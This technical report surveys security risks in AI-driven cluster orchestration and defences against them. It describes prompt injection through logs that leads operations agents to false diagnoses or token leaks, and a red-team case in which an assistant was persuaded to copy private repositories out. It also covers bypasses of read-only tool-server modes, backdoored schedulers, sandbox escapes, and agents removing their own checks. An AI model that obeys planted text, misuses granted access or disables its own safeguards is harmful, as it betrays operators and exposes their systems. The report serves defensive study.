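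AIOpsDoom is harder to catch this way because it causes real errors. If the logs and metrics both show 150 failures and the traces show 147, the largest gap is 2 per cent, which would pass a 5 per cent limit. All three sources correctly show that requests are failing, and only the explanation is false. Bilal and colleagues themselves warn that agreement between sources does not prove the data are right, since related sensors can all be wrong together.

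A better check would test the explanation. If the planted text gives an encryption setting as the cause, the agent could check whether encrypted connections are failing. But an agent with several data sources may not use them this way. In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent looked at network errors, dropped packets and memory use before it read the planted log entry, and at traces afterwards, but it still adopted the false diagnosis.

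### Keeping data apart from instructions

The simplest separation is to mark retrieved text as data before a model reads it. Manivannan and Alharthi propose this for an agent that investigates break-ins to cloud storage. They divide each log record into fields the cloud provider generated, such as the requester's identity, and those the client supplied, such as a file name. Software would limit the length of the client's fields, escape special characters, and enclose the fields in markers with a note that they are not instructions.

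Their prototype groups events into sessions using only provider-generated fields, but it does not implement the other protections, which they say it must do before production use. Unlike AIOpsDoom's attacker, theirs already has working cloud credentials. Marking text as data might not stop AIOpsDoom in any case, because a false diagnosis can mislead an agent that treats it as evidence and not as a command.

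A stricter method follows untrusted text through the system and restricts what the agent can do with it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe designs in which each piece of text carries a label for how far its source can be trusted. Software outside the model keeps the labels and checks them before the agent acts. In the web shop, it could stop the agent from adding a software source whose name came from a visitor's request. RTBAS, one of the systems they discuss, prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo, a general benchmark, with a small loss of usefulness.

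Each field needs its own label. The shop's server writes the log entry, so a single label for the whole entry would mark the attacker's words as coming from a trusted machine. The software also has to store the labels where an attacker cannot forge them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a single planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to link each result to the tool call that produced it and ignore any claims about origin within the text.

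Labels can also spread too far. Suppose an agent summarises texts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and the summary receives the lowest trust level among them:

$$t(\text{summary}) = \min_i t(x_i).$$

One visitor's request would then make the summary of an entire incident untrusted. If the software blocked every change based on that summary, the agent could do very little during an outage. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the origin of each claim. Pasquini and colleagues doubt defences that rely on fixed policies or expected behaviour, because investigating a fault is open-ended and the right steps are hard to predict.

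An agent's memory can also lose the labels. In work that Shah and Kathrotia review, agents merging stored notes often kept a claim but dropped the limits on its source's authority. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system tested. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. An operations agent with the same weakness might save a planted diagnosis in its incident notes and apply the harmful repair weeks later, when it can no longer see the original log entry.

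### How much of the evidence comes from operations agents?

Bilal and colleagues classify only 28 of the 185 sources in their survey as direct evaluations of language models on network or IT operations, and security is the primary subject of just one of those. Another 53 come from outside operations, including research on general-purpose agents. The researchers treat AIOpsDoom as direct evidence that manipulated telemetry can mislead an operations agent, but say much of the other security evidence comes from studies of other kinds of agents.

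An evaluation by Gasmi and others compared two ways of connecting agents to tools across 3,250 attack scenarios and found that the choice of connection changed which attacks were possible. This is a reason to test the connections in an operations agent, but Bilal and colleagues point out that the evaluation gives no estimate of how safe such an agent would be in production. The same caution applies to RTBAS's results and the memory experiments.

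Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes how Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tested a company's internal assistant for managing code repositories and the pipelines that build and release software. The testers got the assistant to treat the interaction as an authorised security exercise and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account.

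According to this account, the testers persuaded the assistant directly, so the test doesn't show that text planted in a log would have worked. The assistant already had legitimate access to the repositories, so the test does show the same misuse of authority. The account doesn't identify the assistant's model, and it includes neither the number of attempts nor a success rate.

Criminals have also used prompt injection. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 Mandiant responded to incidents linked to TeamPCP, a group that stole credentials for AI services. The group's techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners based on language models. Like operations agents, these tools read material that outsiders can write, but Help Net Security does not mention an attack on an operations agent through telemetry.

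Mandiant's testers did not use telemetry, so cleaning it would not have stopped them. The company they tested restricted where the assistant could send data, but its list of approved domains included GitHub and did not distinguish the company's own repositories from the testers'. A rule that also checked the destination account could have blocked the transfer even after the testers had deceived the assistant.

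## Why is the orchestrator's own code an attractive target?

Mandiant's testers had to persuade an assistant to misuse its access. An attacker who takes over the software around a model can skip that step, because this software holds the credentials and carries out the changes. Orchestration software is a better target than most because it can reach many machines. It also changes them all day, so a hostile change may look like ordinary work.

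### What one break-in is worth

Suppose a company runs 20 services, each with its own credential, and an attacker needs a week to break into any one program. Stealing all 20 credentials from the services would take about 20 weeks, but if an orchestrator holds copies of them all, the attacker can steal them in one week by breaking into the orchestrator.

Concentration also helps the defender, since one program is easier to audit and update than 20. But the company only benefits if it makes the orchestrator much harder to break into than an ordinary service.

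In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) modelled attacks on a hospital assistant built around a language model. They drew trees of the steps an attacker could take to alter medical guidance, leak patient records or disrupt the service, and scored how easy each step would be. The attacks converged on a few choke points, including login checks, orchestration logic and the connections to tools. The scores rest partly on assumptions, and the hospital assistant is not a cluster orchestrator, so the model is better evidence of where to look first than of what attackers do.

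Routine changes also make attacks harder to detect. Suppose an orchestrator makes 10,000 changes a day and an attacker is responsible for five of them. If a detector catches 80 per cent of hostile changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 5}{0.8 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 9{,}995} \approx 4\%.$$

A learned controller could make this worse by changing things far more often than a simple rule would, as one autoscaler did when Khilji and colleagues re-ran it.

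Attackers already use routine work as cover. According to Unit 42's *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, the attackers who broke into the Taiwanese cryptocurrency exchange BitoPro in May 2025 activated their scripts during a maintenance window, which helped the fraudulent transfers blend in.

### What counts as the orchestrator's code

In an AI-driven orchestrator, an attacker can change the system's behaviour through several parts that a conventional code review might leave out:

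| Part | What it does | What an attacker could gain by altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Compares the wanted state with the actual state and acts | Use of the controller's account |
| Plug-ins | Add functions, such as a new way to score machines | Often everything the host program can do |
| Tool server | Turns a model's requests into commands | Use of the credentials behind the tools |
| Model weights | Determine the model's output | Chosen decisions, perhaps only after a hidden trigger |
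| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions | Different goals or limits in every task |
| Reward function | Scores decisions during training | A worse policy after the next training run |
| Update channel | Delivers new versions | Any of the above, on every cluster that installs the update |

A neural network's weights are the hardest of these to inspect, because they are a long list of numbers that a reviewer can't read line by line like a controller's code.

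### A stolen token at a cryptocurrency exchange

In mid-2025 Unit 42 observed a break-in at a cryptocurrency exchange, which it does not name. It connects the attack to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group also known as Lazarus. The attack went as follows:

1. The attackers sent a developer a targeted deceptive message and gained lasting access to the developer's computer.
2. They used the developer's open, privileged cloud session to start a malicious pod in the production cluster.
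3. The pod exposed the token of its service account. This account belonged to a delivery system, which automates the release of software and manages workloads, and it had broad permissions.
4. With the token, the attackers listed Secrets, interacted with workloads across namespaces and hid a backdoor in a production pod.
5. They moved from the cluster into the wider cloud platform, collected more credentials and reached the exchange's financial systems.

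The attackers stole millions in cryptocurrency. They used the developer's session to start a pod in production, then used the delivery system's token to move from that pod to workloads throughout the cluster.

Unit 42 blames overly permissive RBAC. But a delivery system has to deploy software in many places, and its permission to create pods would have given the attackers access to Secrets even without permission to read them. A separate account for each namespace would have limited the theft more than removing the permission to read Secrets.

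Unit 42 does not mention an AI controller in this attack, but the token of an AI resource manager with similar permissions would have been just as useful to the attackers.

### How common is token theft?

Unit 42 reports that Kubernetes-related attacks, including token theft, rose by 282 per cent in a year. The figure comes from alerts of at least low severity that its products raised in Kubernetes environments and linked to token theft. These alerts rose from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025.

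An alert is a sign of suspicious activity, not proof that anyone stole a token. More than half of the 2025 alerts (275,210) came in December. Unit 42 attributes that spike to React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework that let attackers run commands inside containers. Without December in either year, the increase is 70 per cent. Fifty customers accounted for 97.6 per cent of the alerts.

Unit 42 also saw suspicious activity related to possible theft of service-account tokens in 22 per cent of cloud environments in 2025, a figure less sensitive to a few noisy customers than the first. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise underpinned 83 per cent of compromises in the second half of that year. That figure covers more than Kubernetes tokens, but like the exchange case, it suggests that attackers often get in by using a genuine identity.

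### When a platform runs its users' text as code

Some orchestration software runs text from its users as code, which gives attackers a way in. Companies use n8n, a workflow platform, to link services, for example to send a message from a web form to a language model and email the answer. n8n stores the keys and passwords of every service it connects, so it concentrates credentials as Kubernetes does, although it does not assign workloads to machines.

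Users of n8n can write expressions, such as one that inserts a customer's name into an email, and n8n runs them as JavaScript. A sandbox should let an expression use the workflow's data but not the rest of the program. n8n's sandbox parses each expression and rewrites any names that could reach something dangerous. How it rewrites a name depends on the type of syntax around it.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, measured how much of the language this sandbox took into account:

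$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{syntax types the sandbox handles}}{\text{syntax types in the specification}} = \frac{25}{72} \approx 35\%$$

The sandbox left a name unchanged when it appeared inside one of the other 47 types. In February 2026, Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security found that one of these types let an expression escape the sandbox and run any command on the host. The expression bypassed all nine security fixes n8n had released the month before, because they checked expressions as they ran and the escape took effect earlier, during the rewriting. n8n has since fixed this gap.

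Coverage is a rough guide to risk because an unhandled type may be harmless. The paper is also unclear about the other 46 types. In one place it says that nobody had tested them individually, and in another that the researchers ran test expressions, written by a language model, for every unhandled type. Full coverage would not prove a sandbox safe either. In December 2025 the same researchers had escaped the sandbox with an ordinary function call, one of the 25 types on the list.

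Cohen and Fogel call this kind of sandbox "unfixable" because its developers have to list every danger in a language that keeps growing. Java's SecurityManager and vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox, both went through repeated escapes and repairs before their developers deprecated them. This history is a strong reason not to rely on such a sandbox as the only barrier, although it doesn't prove that no version could work.

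They recommend permitting only the syntax that workflows need. But their list of broken products includes expr-eval, which they describe as an evaluator of this stricter kind, so they also want platforms to run expressions in a separate process that cannot reach the decrypted credentials. In n8n, the expressions and the encryption key shared one process, so a sandbox escape exposed every stored credential.

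Another flaw let someone without an account attack n8n. Suppose a public form asks for a visitor's name and then shows it in a thank-you message. n8n first inserted the name into the page as plain text, which was safe. It then searched the finished page for expressions and ran any it found, including one the visitor had typed as a name. Cohen and Fogel point out that an audit of either step alone would find nothing wrong. n8n removed the second step, which the forms did not need.

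The researchers also showed what an attacker could do after an escape by changing the stored address of an AI provider. n8n then sent its requests through the researchers' server, which copied the keys and content and passed everything on. The workflows still finished normally. These were demonstrations, not break-ins at companies that use n8n.

### ShadowRay: a cluster that runs any job it receives

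Criminals have attacked clusters that run Ray, an open-source framework that distributes and schedules AI work across many machines. Ray accepts jobs over a network, and a job can contain any code. Until November 2025, open-source Ray did not check who submitted a job, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), an article from Ray's developer, Anyscale. On a private network only colleagues could submit jobs, but if an administrator left the server open to the internet, anyone could.

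MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign to between September 2023 and March 2024, with targets in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign by different attackers. Both work for Oligo Security, which also uncovered the first campaign.

In the second campaign, the attackers sent small test jobs to find servers that would run their code. They then submitted a job that retrieved a list of the cluster's machines from Ray and scheduled a malicious program on each one. Because Ray's scheduler distributed the program, the attackers didn't need to exploit another flaw to spread through the cluster.

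The attackers mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and opened remote connections, one of which lasted 22 hours. They used only about 60 per cent of the processors to avoid notice. On at least one cluster, they used nearly 24 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first report. Some of these servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that telemetry from a second security company, TXOne Networks, shows several groups exploiting the flaw, including established botnets.

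Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw. Ray's *Security* documentation states that Ray is meant to run trusted code on a safe network, that isolation must come from outside the cluster, and that workloads needing isolation from each other should run on separate clusters. The maintainers are right that a fix could not stop Ray from running users' code, because that is its purpose. But Ray could still have checked who was submitting the code. Judging by the number of exposed servers, many administrators probably did not know about the documentation's warning or ignored it.

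Ray added such a check in version 2.52.0. Everyone on a cluster shares one token, so the check blocks outsiders but doesn't separate the cluster's users from one another, and anyone who steals the token can run any code. Ray's documentation describes the check as an extra layer, not a substitute for a controlled network. Saglam says it will become the default in a later release, so administrators of earlier versions may still have to turn it on.

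### Flaws in the tool servers between models and Kubernetes

An operations agent may reach a cluster through a tool server, which turns the model's requests into commands. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package* lists six flaws from 2025 and 2026 in one such server, `mcp-server-kubernetes`. Five of them let text in a request add commands or options that the server's developers had not intended.

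GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes a flaw that combines this mistake with prompt injection. An attacker with limited access to a cluster could plant a line in an application's log. If an administrator then asked an agent to read the log, and the agent followed the planted text, the tool server would send its next request to the attacker's machine along with the administrator's token. The attacker could then use the token without the agent, whereas the AIOpsDoom attacker used an agent's permissions for one harmful repair.

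The full attack worked on a small test cluster with Claude Haiku as the agent, but the advisory gives no success rate. It rates the flaw 6.1, or "medium". The score includes no harm to data integrity or service availability, even though the advisory says the thief gains all of the stolen account's permissions. An administrator who sorted updates by score alone might delay this one too long.

The same server had a setting that was supposed to limit agents to read-only access. According to *CVE-2026-46519 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the server left forbidden tools off the list shown to agents but still ran them if an agent called one by name. An agent given only query tools, the lowest level of autonomy in the survey by Bilal and colleagues, could still have deleted workloads.

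The developers fixed these two flaws in versions 3.7.0 and 3.6.0. Another flaw then let attackers bypass the server's check for dangerous options and capture a token again. Cal-CSIC's *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), a warning from California's cybersecurity centre, urged users in July to install version 3.9.0, which fixes this flaw.

Other developers made similar mistakes. Another server, `mcp-kubernetes-server`, checked only the first word of a command to decide whether it would change anything, so a deletion could get through if it followed a harmless command. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025) lists no fix for this flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) records that the server's read-only mode also did not prevent outsiders from running commands on the host machine. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for kubectl-mcp-server Command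 Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2025-69902)* describes command injection in a third server.

None of these advisories reports an attack on a real company. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) lists the planted-log flaw as absent from the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. This is weak evidence of safety, because the entry dates from June 2026, when the flaw had just become public, and because a thief's later requests would carry a genuine administrator's token and might attract little attention.

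### What an independent audit can find

Software developers have several ways to scrutinise code and control how it reaches users. Each addresses a different threat:

| Remedy | Threat it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent code audit | Flaws that the developers overlooked | Later changes, and flaws that arise between components |
| Signed builds | Changes to a release after signing | Flaws and malicious code already in the release |
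| Provenance records | A release from an unknown source or build machine | Bad code in the recorded source |
| Dependency control | Unapproved or known-vulnerable packages | Undiscovered flaws in approved packages |
| Signed models and prompts | Replacement of the weights or standing instructions | Poisoned training, and text that the model reads at work |
| Review of AI-written code | Mistakes and unnecessary permissions in generated code | Faults that the reviewer also overlooks |

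An audit would probably have caught many of the flaws in the tool servers. Command injection is a familiar mistake, and an auditor can look for it by tracing each piece of outside text to the command that uses it. In `mcp-server-kubernetes`, an auditor could have seen from the code that one tool split its command at every space, while the others, as GitLab notes, used a safer method.

The n8n form would be harder to audit, because an auditor would have to follow the visitor's text through both steps. In Ray, an auditor would find that the interface works as documented, and would then disagree with the maintainers about the design, as already happens.

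Audits also go out of date. n8n released nine fixes in January 2026, and researchers had bypassed them by 7 February. Cohen and Fogel say they found this bypass with help from a language model, and estimate that generating and testing expressions for all 47 gaps would take hours rather than months. Auditors can use the same method, but an attacker needs only one gap they missed.

### Signatures, provenance and dependencies

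A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a file $m$, and anyone with the matching public key $k$ can check it. If

$$\text{Verify}(k, m, \sigma) = \text{true},$$

then someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The check would give the same answer for a secure tool server and for one that hands over administrators' tokens. If an attacker takes over the update channel and the private key, malicious updates will pass it too.

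At the cryptocurrency exchange, a rule that admitted only signed container images might have blocked the malicious pod if the attackers had brought their own image. But they could perhaps have started an approved image with a different command, because its signature would not cover settings in the pod's manifest. Once they had the delivery system's token, they could read Secrets without passing through admission control. The software that checks signatures can also have flaws, as Kyverno, a Kubernetes policy engine, has had.

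A provenance record adds information about a build's origin, usually the source code version, build machine and packages used. This would expose a release that an attacker had built elsewhere under the project's name. If the attacker had instead slipped malicious code into the project's official source, the record would be accurate but the release would still be harmful. Administrators could then use the record to help find every cluster that ran the affected version.

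Many orchestration programs depend on packages that their developers did not write. According to Cohen and Fogel, the flaw in expr-eval spread to thousands of AI applications through LangChain.js, a toolkit for building language-model programs. Attackers also target this supply chain on purpose. Unit 42 describes one such attack by TeamPCP, the group that stole credentials for AI services. The attack had run in three waves by late March 2026. Unit 42 advises identifying vulnerable packages and tightening the policies of the pipelines that build and release software.

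One common control is to pin every package to an exact version, so that a malicious update isn't installed automatically. But if the pinned version turns out to be vulnerable, it stays in use until someone updates it. A company that had pinned `mcp-server-kubernetes` to version 3.5 would have had to update promptly three times to avoid the flaws that the developers fixed in versions 3.6.0, 3.7.0 and 3.9.0.

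Signing a model stops an intruder from swapping its weights, but it doesn't help if the trainer is dishonest. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the party that trained the scheduler also planted the backdoor, and could have signed the result. A record of the training data, reward function and training code would give an investigator more to check, but it might not include rewards that someone altered during training.

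Signing an agent's standing instructions has a similar limit, because nobody can sign in advance the logs and tickets the agent will read. Signing also doesn't protect the connection to the model. After the redirection that Cohen and Fogel demonstrated on n8n, the model and prompts would have passed every signature check while an attacker's server read the traffic.

### Controllers that a language model wrote

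Developers can have a language model write a controller or tool server. The studies by Vargas and colleagues and by Shaw found many security faults in generated configuration files, but neither tested controller code, so their fault rates can't be applied to it. Even so, like the price-report manifest, a generated tool server could pass every functional test and still have a security flaw.

A reviewer of generated code should focus on where outside text enters a command, which permissions the program requests and which new packages it installs. A second model can do the review more cheaply, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

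Review matters most when an operations agent can edit its own tool server. The agent could remove a check that blocks some of its repairs, just as it might widen a role to clear an access-denied error. A company can prevent this by letting the agent propose such edits but requiring a person to approve and release them from an account the agent cannot reach.

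## What can be checked before and after an automated change?

An orchestrator may change a cluster thousands of times a day, so software has to do most of the checking, whereas a person can review the few edits an agent makes to its own tool server. Wu and colleagues group the checks in the studies they reviewed by what each establishes: that a model's output is well formed, that the decision is sound, that carrying it out is safe, or that the system recovered afterwards. They add that a check's value depends on whether it can prevent, redirect or reverse the action. A scanner that only logs warnings, for example, cannot do any of these.

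### A change that most checks would pass

Suppose an AI resource manager finds that the web shop's `checkout` service is running out of memory. It updates the service's Deployment to raise the memory limit from 512 to 1,024 megabytes. The same update also changes the service account from `checkout`, which can read one ConfigMap, to `shop-installer`, which an administrator once bound to `cluster-admin`. The API server authorizes the request because the manager's role lets it update Deployments, and RBAC does not check which fields an update changes.

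| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The request is well formed | Passes |
| Constraint solver | The larger workload fits on a machine | Passes if a machine has enough free memory |
| Admission policy | The request breaks no written rule | Fails only if a rule covers the service account |
| Reasoning over access policies | The workload gains no permissions | Fails if the analysis includes the new account |
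| Proof of the controller's code | The controller will bring about the requested state | Passes |
| Proof of the scheduling policy | The scheduler will avoid certain decisions | Passes, because it covers only scheduling |
| Monitoring afterwards | The service is healthy | Passes |

Only two of the seven could stop the change, and both depend on someone having thought about service accounts beforehand.

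### Valid syntax and feasible placement

Schema validation confirms that a memory limit is a quantity and that a service account is a name, so it accepts either `shop-installer` or `checkout` as the account. Some systems also compare a model's output with the current state of the resources they manage. In CollabIoT, which turns model-written policies into device permissions, a program looks up the current policy and the state of the devices before accepting a new policy. A check like this could reject a policy for a device that someone has since removed.

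A constraint solver can establish whether a placement is possible. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if workload $i$ runs on machine $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $m_i$ be the memory the workload needs, and let $M_j$ be the memory on the machine. Then a feasible placement has to satisfy

$$\sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i m_i x_{ij} \le M_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The first condition requires each workload to be placed exactly once, and the second keeps every machine within its capacity. Integer linear programming searches for values of $x_{ij}$ that meet all such conditions and optimize an objective, such as cost.

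LLMSched combines this method with a language model. The model proposes candidate schedules based on how busy the cluster is, which tasks depend on one another and what level of service each task needs. The solver then refines them under the resource constraints. If the model put the enlarged `checkout` service on a machine with only 700 megabytes free, the solver would have to move it. LLMSched was tested on data recorded from production clusters, and also with components removed one at a time. Wu and colleagues consider removing components better evidence of what each part contributes than comparing whole systems.

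Language models need this kind of filter because they often break constraints when they write schedules directly. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tested thirteen models on six families of scheduling problems, using a solver to determine which schedules were feasible and which were best. The models largely failed, and whether their schedules met the constraints could depend on the problem's wording. The benchmark generated its problems from templates and did not use the models' extended reasoning modes, so a model that reasons for longer might do better. A solver would still be useful because it can verify each schedule, so operators would not have to rely on the model's average accuracy.

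Wu and colleagues count a component as a filter only if it enforces an explicit condition under which it can reject the model's proposal. Some components that receive a model's suggestions do not meet this test. Semantic Soft Affinity, for example, turns a user's written wishes into preferences that the scheduler adds to its scores. These preferences influence the scheduler's choice but cannot rule out any option.

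Even a strict solver enforces only the constraints it is given. If two tenants don't trust each other, an engineer could keep their workloads $a$ and $b$ on separate machines by adding $x_{aj} + x_{bj} \le 1$ for every machine $j$. This is a hard constraint, like the one that rules out the shared machine in the two-machine example. But none of these constraints covers service accounts, so the solver would approve the change to `checkout` if it found enough memory.

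### What an admission policy can reject

Admission control is the first point at which a cluster can check the contents of an authorized request against the cluster owner's rules. Administrators can write these rules as Kubernetes' built-in validating admission policies or use a separate policy engine such as Kyverno. A rule can refer to the new object, the object it would replace, and the requester's identity. An administrator could therefore reject any update in which the resource manager changes the service account, but still let it change the memory limit.

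This rule works only on updates, because it compares the new object with the old one. If the manager can also delete and create Deployments, it could delete `checkout` and recreate it with the `shop-installer` account. There would then be no old object to compare, and the rule would need a list of the accounts each workload may use.

Applying the rule to pods would not work either. Kubernetes' built-in controllers send the requests to create a Deployment's pods under their own accounts, so a rule that matches on the resource manager's name would never apply to them. The administrator has to apply the rule to the Deployment, or write a rule for pods that does not depend on who sends the request.

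The rule would also miss a change made outside the Deployment. If someone bound `cluster-admin` to the existing `checkout` account, the Deployment would stay the same while its pods gained control of the cluster. A second rule could cover role bindings, but administrators may struggle to list every way to gain a permission in advance.

### When the policy checker became the deputy

A policy engine that serves a whole cluster needs broad permissions, which can make it a target. In 2026, Arad Cohen, a researcher at the security company Akamai, described a flaw in one such engine, Kyverno, that let a tenant with rights in one namespace read data from others.

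Kyverno lets users write policies for their own namespaces. A policy can make Kyverno fetch information from the API server, such as a list of approved container images, before judging a request. Kyverno fetches the data with its own permissions, so it first has to confirm that the policy's author is allowed to read that data. It did this by checking the address in the policy, but the code that checked the address interpreted it differently from the code that fetched the data. As a result, an address could appear to belong to the author's namespace and still retrieve data from the whole cluster.

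The attacker also needed a way to see the data. When Kyverno rejects a request, it returns an error message with the reason, and whoever writes the policy can include fetched data in that message. In Akamai's demonstration, a user wrote a policy that always rejected a request, then read the contents of another namespace's ConfigMap in the error message. A check against the API server beforehand had shown that this user could not read the ConfigMap directly.

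This was a confused deputy attack on Kyverno, which administrators install to enforce security rules. The weakness lay between two steps, as it did in n8n's public form. Kyverno's maintainers had already tried to enforce the same namespace boundary that year when they fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2026-22039.

The new flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, although the demonstrated attack required permission to write Kyverno policies. The attack would be harder on a cluster where only administrators have that permission. Akamai found vulnerable versions in 4 per cent of the enterprise networks in its telemetry. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.19.2. Arad Cohen advises developers to use a dedicated URL parser and to exclude the data a policy engine fetches from its error messages.

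### Reasoning over every possible request

An admission policy judges one request at a time. Automated reasoning can instead compare everything that two access policies allow. An early large-scale example was Zelkova, which Amazon engineers described in 2018. It translates Amazon cloud policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether any values make a formula true. To find out whether a new policy is more permissive than an old one, the solver looks for a request $r$ such that

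$$\text{allow}_{\text{new}}(r) \wedge \neg\, \text{allow}_{\text{old}}(r).$$

If the solver finds such a request $r$, the new policy permits something the old one did not. If it proves that no such request exists, the new policy permits nothing new. The solver does not have to try requests one by one, which would be impractical because these policies combine permissions, refusals, wildcards and conditions in too many ways. Amazon later designed Cedar, a policy language it made open-source in 2023, partly so that software could analyse policies in this way.

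Kubernetes roles are simpler to compare because RBAC has no "deny" rules. The harder task is choosing what to compare. The change to `checkout` edits no role and no binding, so a tool that compared the cluster's roles before and after would find them identical. The tool has to compare what the workload can do under each account:

$$E(\texttt{shop-installer}) \setminus E(\texttt{checkout}) \neq \varnothing,$$

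where $E$ is an account's set of effective permissions, including those it can reach indirectly. The difference here is nearly every permission in the cluster, so the check fails and the update stops.

A pass would show only that the change added no permissions. If `checkout` had already been running under `shop-installer`, resizing it would add none, so the change would pass. Some changes also need new permissions, and no solver can verify that the business reason for them is genuine.

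Wu and colleagues suggest future research on a similar approach, in which a language model would generate a configuration, an external verifier would check it against the system's current resources, permissions and policies, and the model would repair any conflict. Most of the configuration studies they reviewed used simpler checks, so the mathematics of policy comparison is much more developed than its use in model-driven orchestration.

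### Proving that a controller works

After the API server accepts a change, a controller has to carry it out. Controllers can fail in ways that are hard to test for because machines crash, messages arrive late and other controllers alter the same objects. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents Sieve, a tool that distorts a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then looks for harmful differences in the outcome. Sieve found 46 serious faults in ten popular controllers, though such tests cannot show that no faults remain.

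In *Anvil* (2024), Sun, Ma and colleagues tried to prove correctness instead. They give the example of a controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, by creating a network service, then a ConfigMap, then the application itself. If the controller crashes after the first step, it restarts, detects the network service, and skips to the last step without checking for the ConfigMap. It never creates the ConfigMap, however often it runs.

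The property they prove rules this out. For every description $d$ of a wanted state,

$$\Box\big(\Box\,\text{desire}(d) \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box\,\text{match}(d)\big).$$

Here $\Box$ means "always from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later time". If the desired state stops changing, the cluster will eventually match it and keep matching it, but the formula doesn't specify how long this may take.

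A developer writes the controller in Rust, along with a mathematical model of it. The developer then proves that the code behaves like the model and that the model has the property in a simulated environment with a network, an API server, other controllers and faults. A program checks both proofs.

The proof holds however many times the controller crashes, as long as the crashes eventually stop, since a controller that kept crashing could never finish. It also assumes that certain built-in controllers eventually stop interfering, that the model of Kubernetes is accurate, and that the compiler, operating system and proof checker are correct.

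Sun and colleagues verified controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging tool FluentBit. Together they have 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof. Each took about two and a half person-months to write and verify, and a laptop could recheck any of them in under three minutes. Adding a feature to the FluentBit controller and updating its proof took less than a day on average.

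Work on the proofs exposed faults that extensive testing had missed. A widely used ZooKeeper controller could get stuck if it crashed at a particular moment while changing the number of servers. The official RabbitMQ controller could give two installations' network services the same name, so the installations kept overwriting each other's settings. Later functional tests of the three verified controllers found one fault, in the verified ZooKeeper controller. A verified controller can still have faults in code that the proof assumes is correct, or in behaviour that the specification leaves out.

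A verified controller would not protect the altered `checkout` service, because the desired state now includes `shop-installer` and the controller would reliably start the pods under that account. Preventing this would require proving a different property, for example that the controller never changes a workload's service account. Anvil supports properties of this kind. Sun and colleagues proved that their RabbitMQ controller never reduces the number of servers, because doing so could lose data.

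In a later dissertation, Sun (2025) calls the general property a first step towards formally verified controllers. A copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms mentions work on more controllers, including some built into Kubernetes, but gives no results. These methods suit the conventional program that carries out a model's proposals but do not apply to the model's own judgement.

### Proving properties of a neural scheduler

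Engineers can also verify some learned policies. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, presented a tool called whiRL and applied it to three systems, one of them DeepRM. Given a neural network $N$, a condition $P$ on its input and a condition $Q$ on its output, the underlying verifier looks for an input $x$ such that

$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)).$$

$Q$ describes the bad outcome. For a scheduler that places jobs, $P$ might be that machine A hosts an untrusted tenant while machine B is free, and $Q$ that the network picks A. If the verifier finds an input that meets $P$ and leads to $Q$, that input is a concrete example of the fault. If it proves that no such input exists, the network avoids the fault for every input that meets $P$, even if there are infinitely many.

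A scheduler makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the next. whiRL therefore looks for sequences of $k$ states that start in a permitted state and reach a bad one:

$$I(x_1) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i).$$

$I$ denotes the permitted starting states, $T$ denotes the possible transitions, and $B$ denotes the bad states. whiRL tests a sequence of three decisions by joining three copies of the network and verifying them as a single network.

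In the worst case, the work of checking $k$ decisions by a network with $n$ neurons grows as $2^{kn}$. DeepRM has 20 neurons, so one decision gives about a million cases and three give about $10^{18}$. Verifiers usually do much better because they can rule out many cases together, but this growth explains why whiRL suits small networks such as DeepRM and Decima, which has 48 neurons. In 2021, verifiers could handle tens of thousands of neurons at most, far too few for the language model behind an operations agent.

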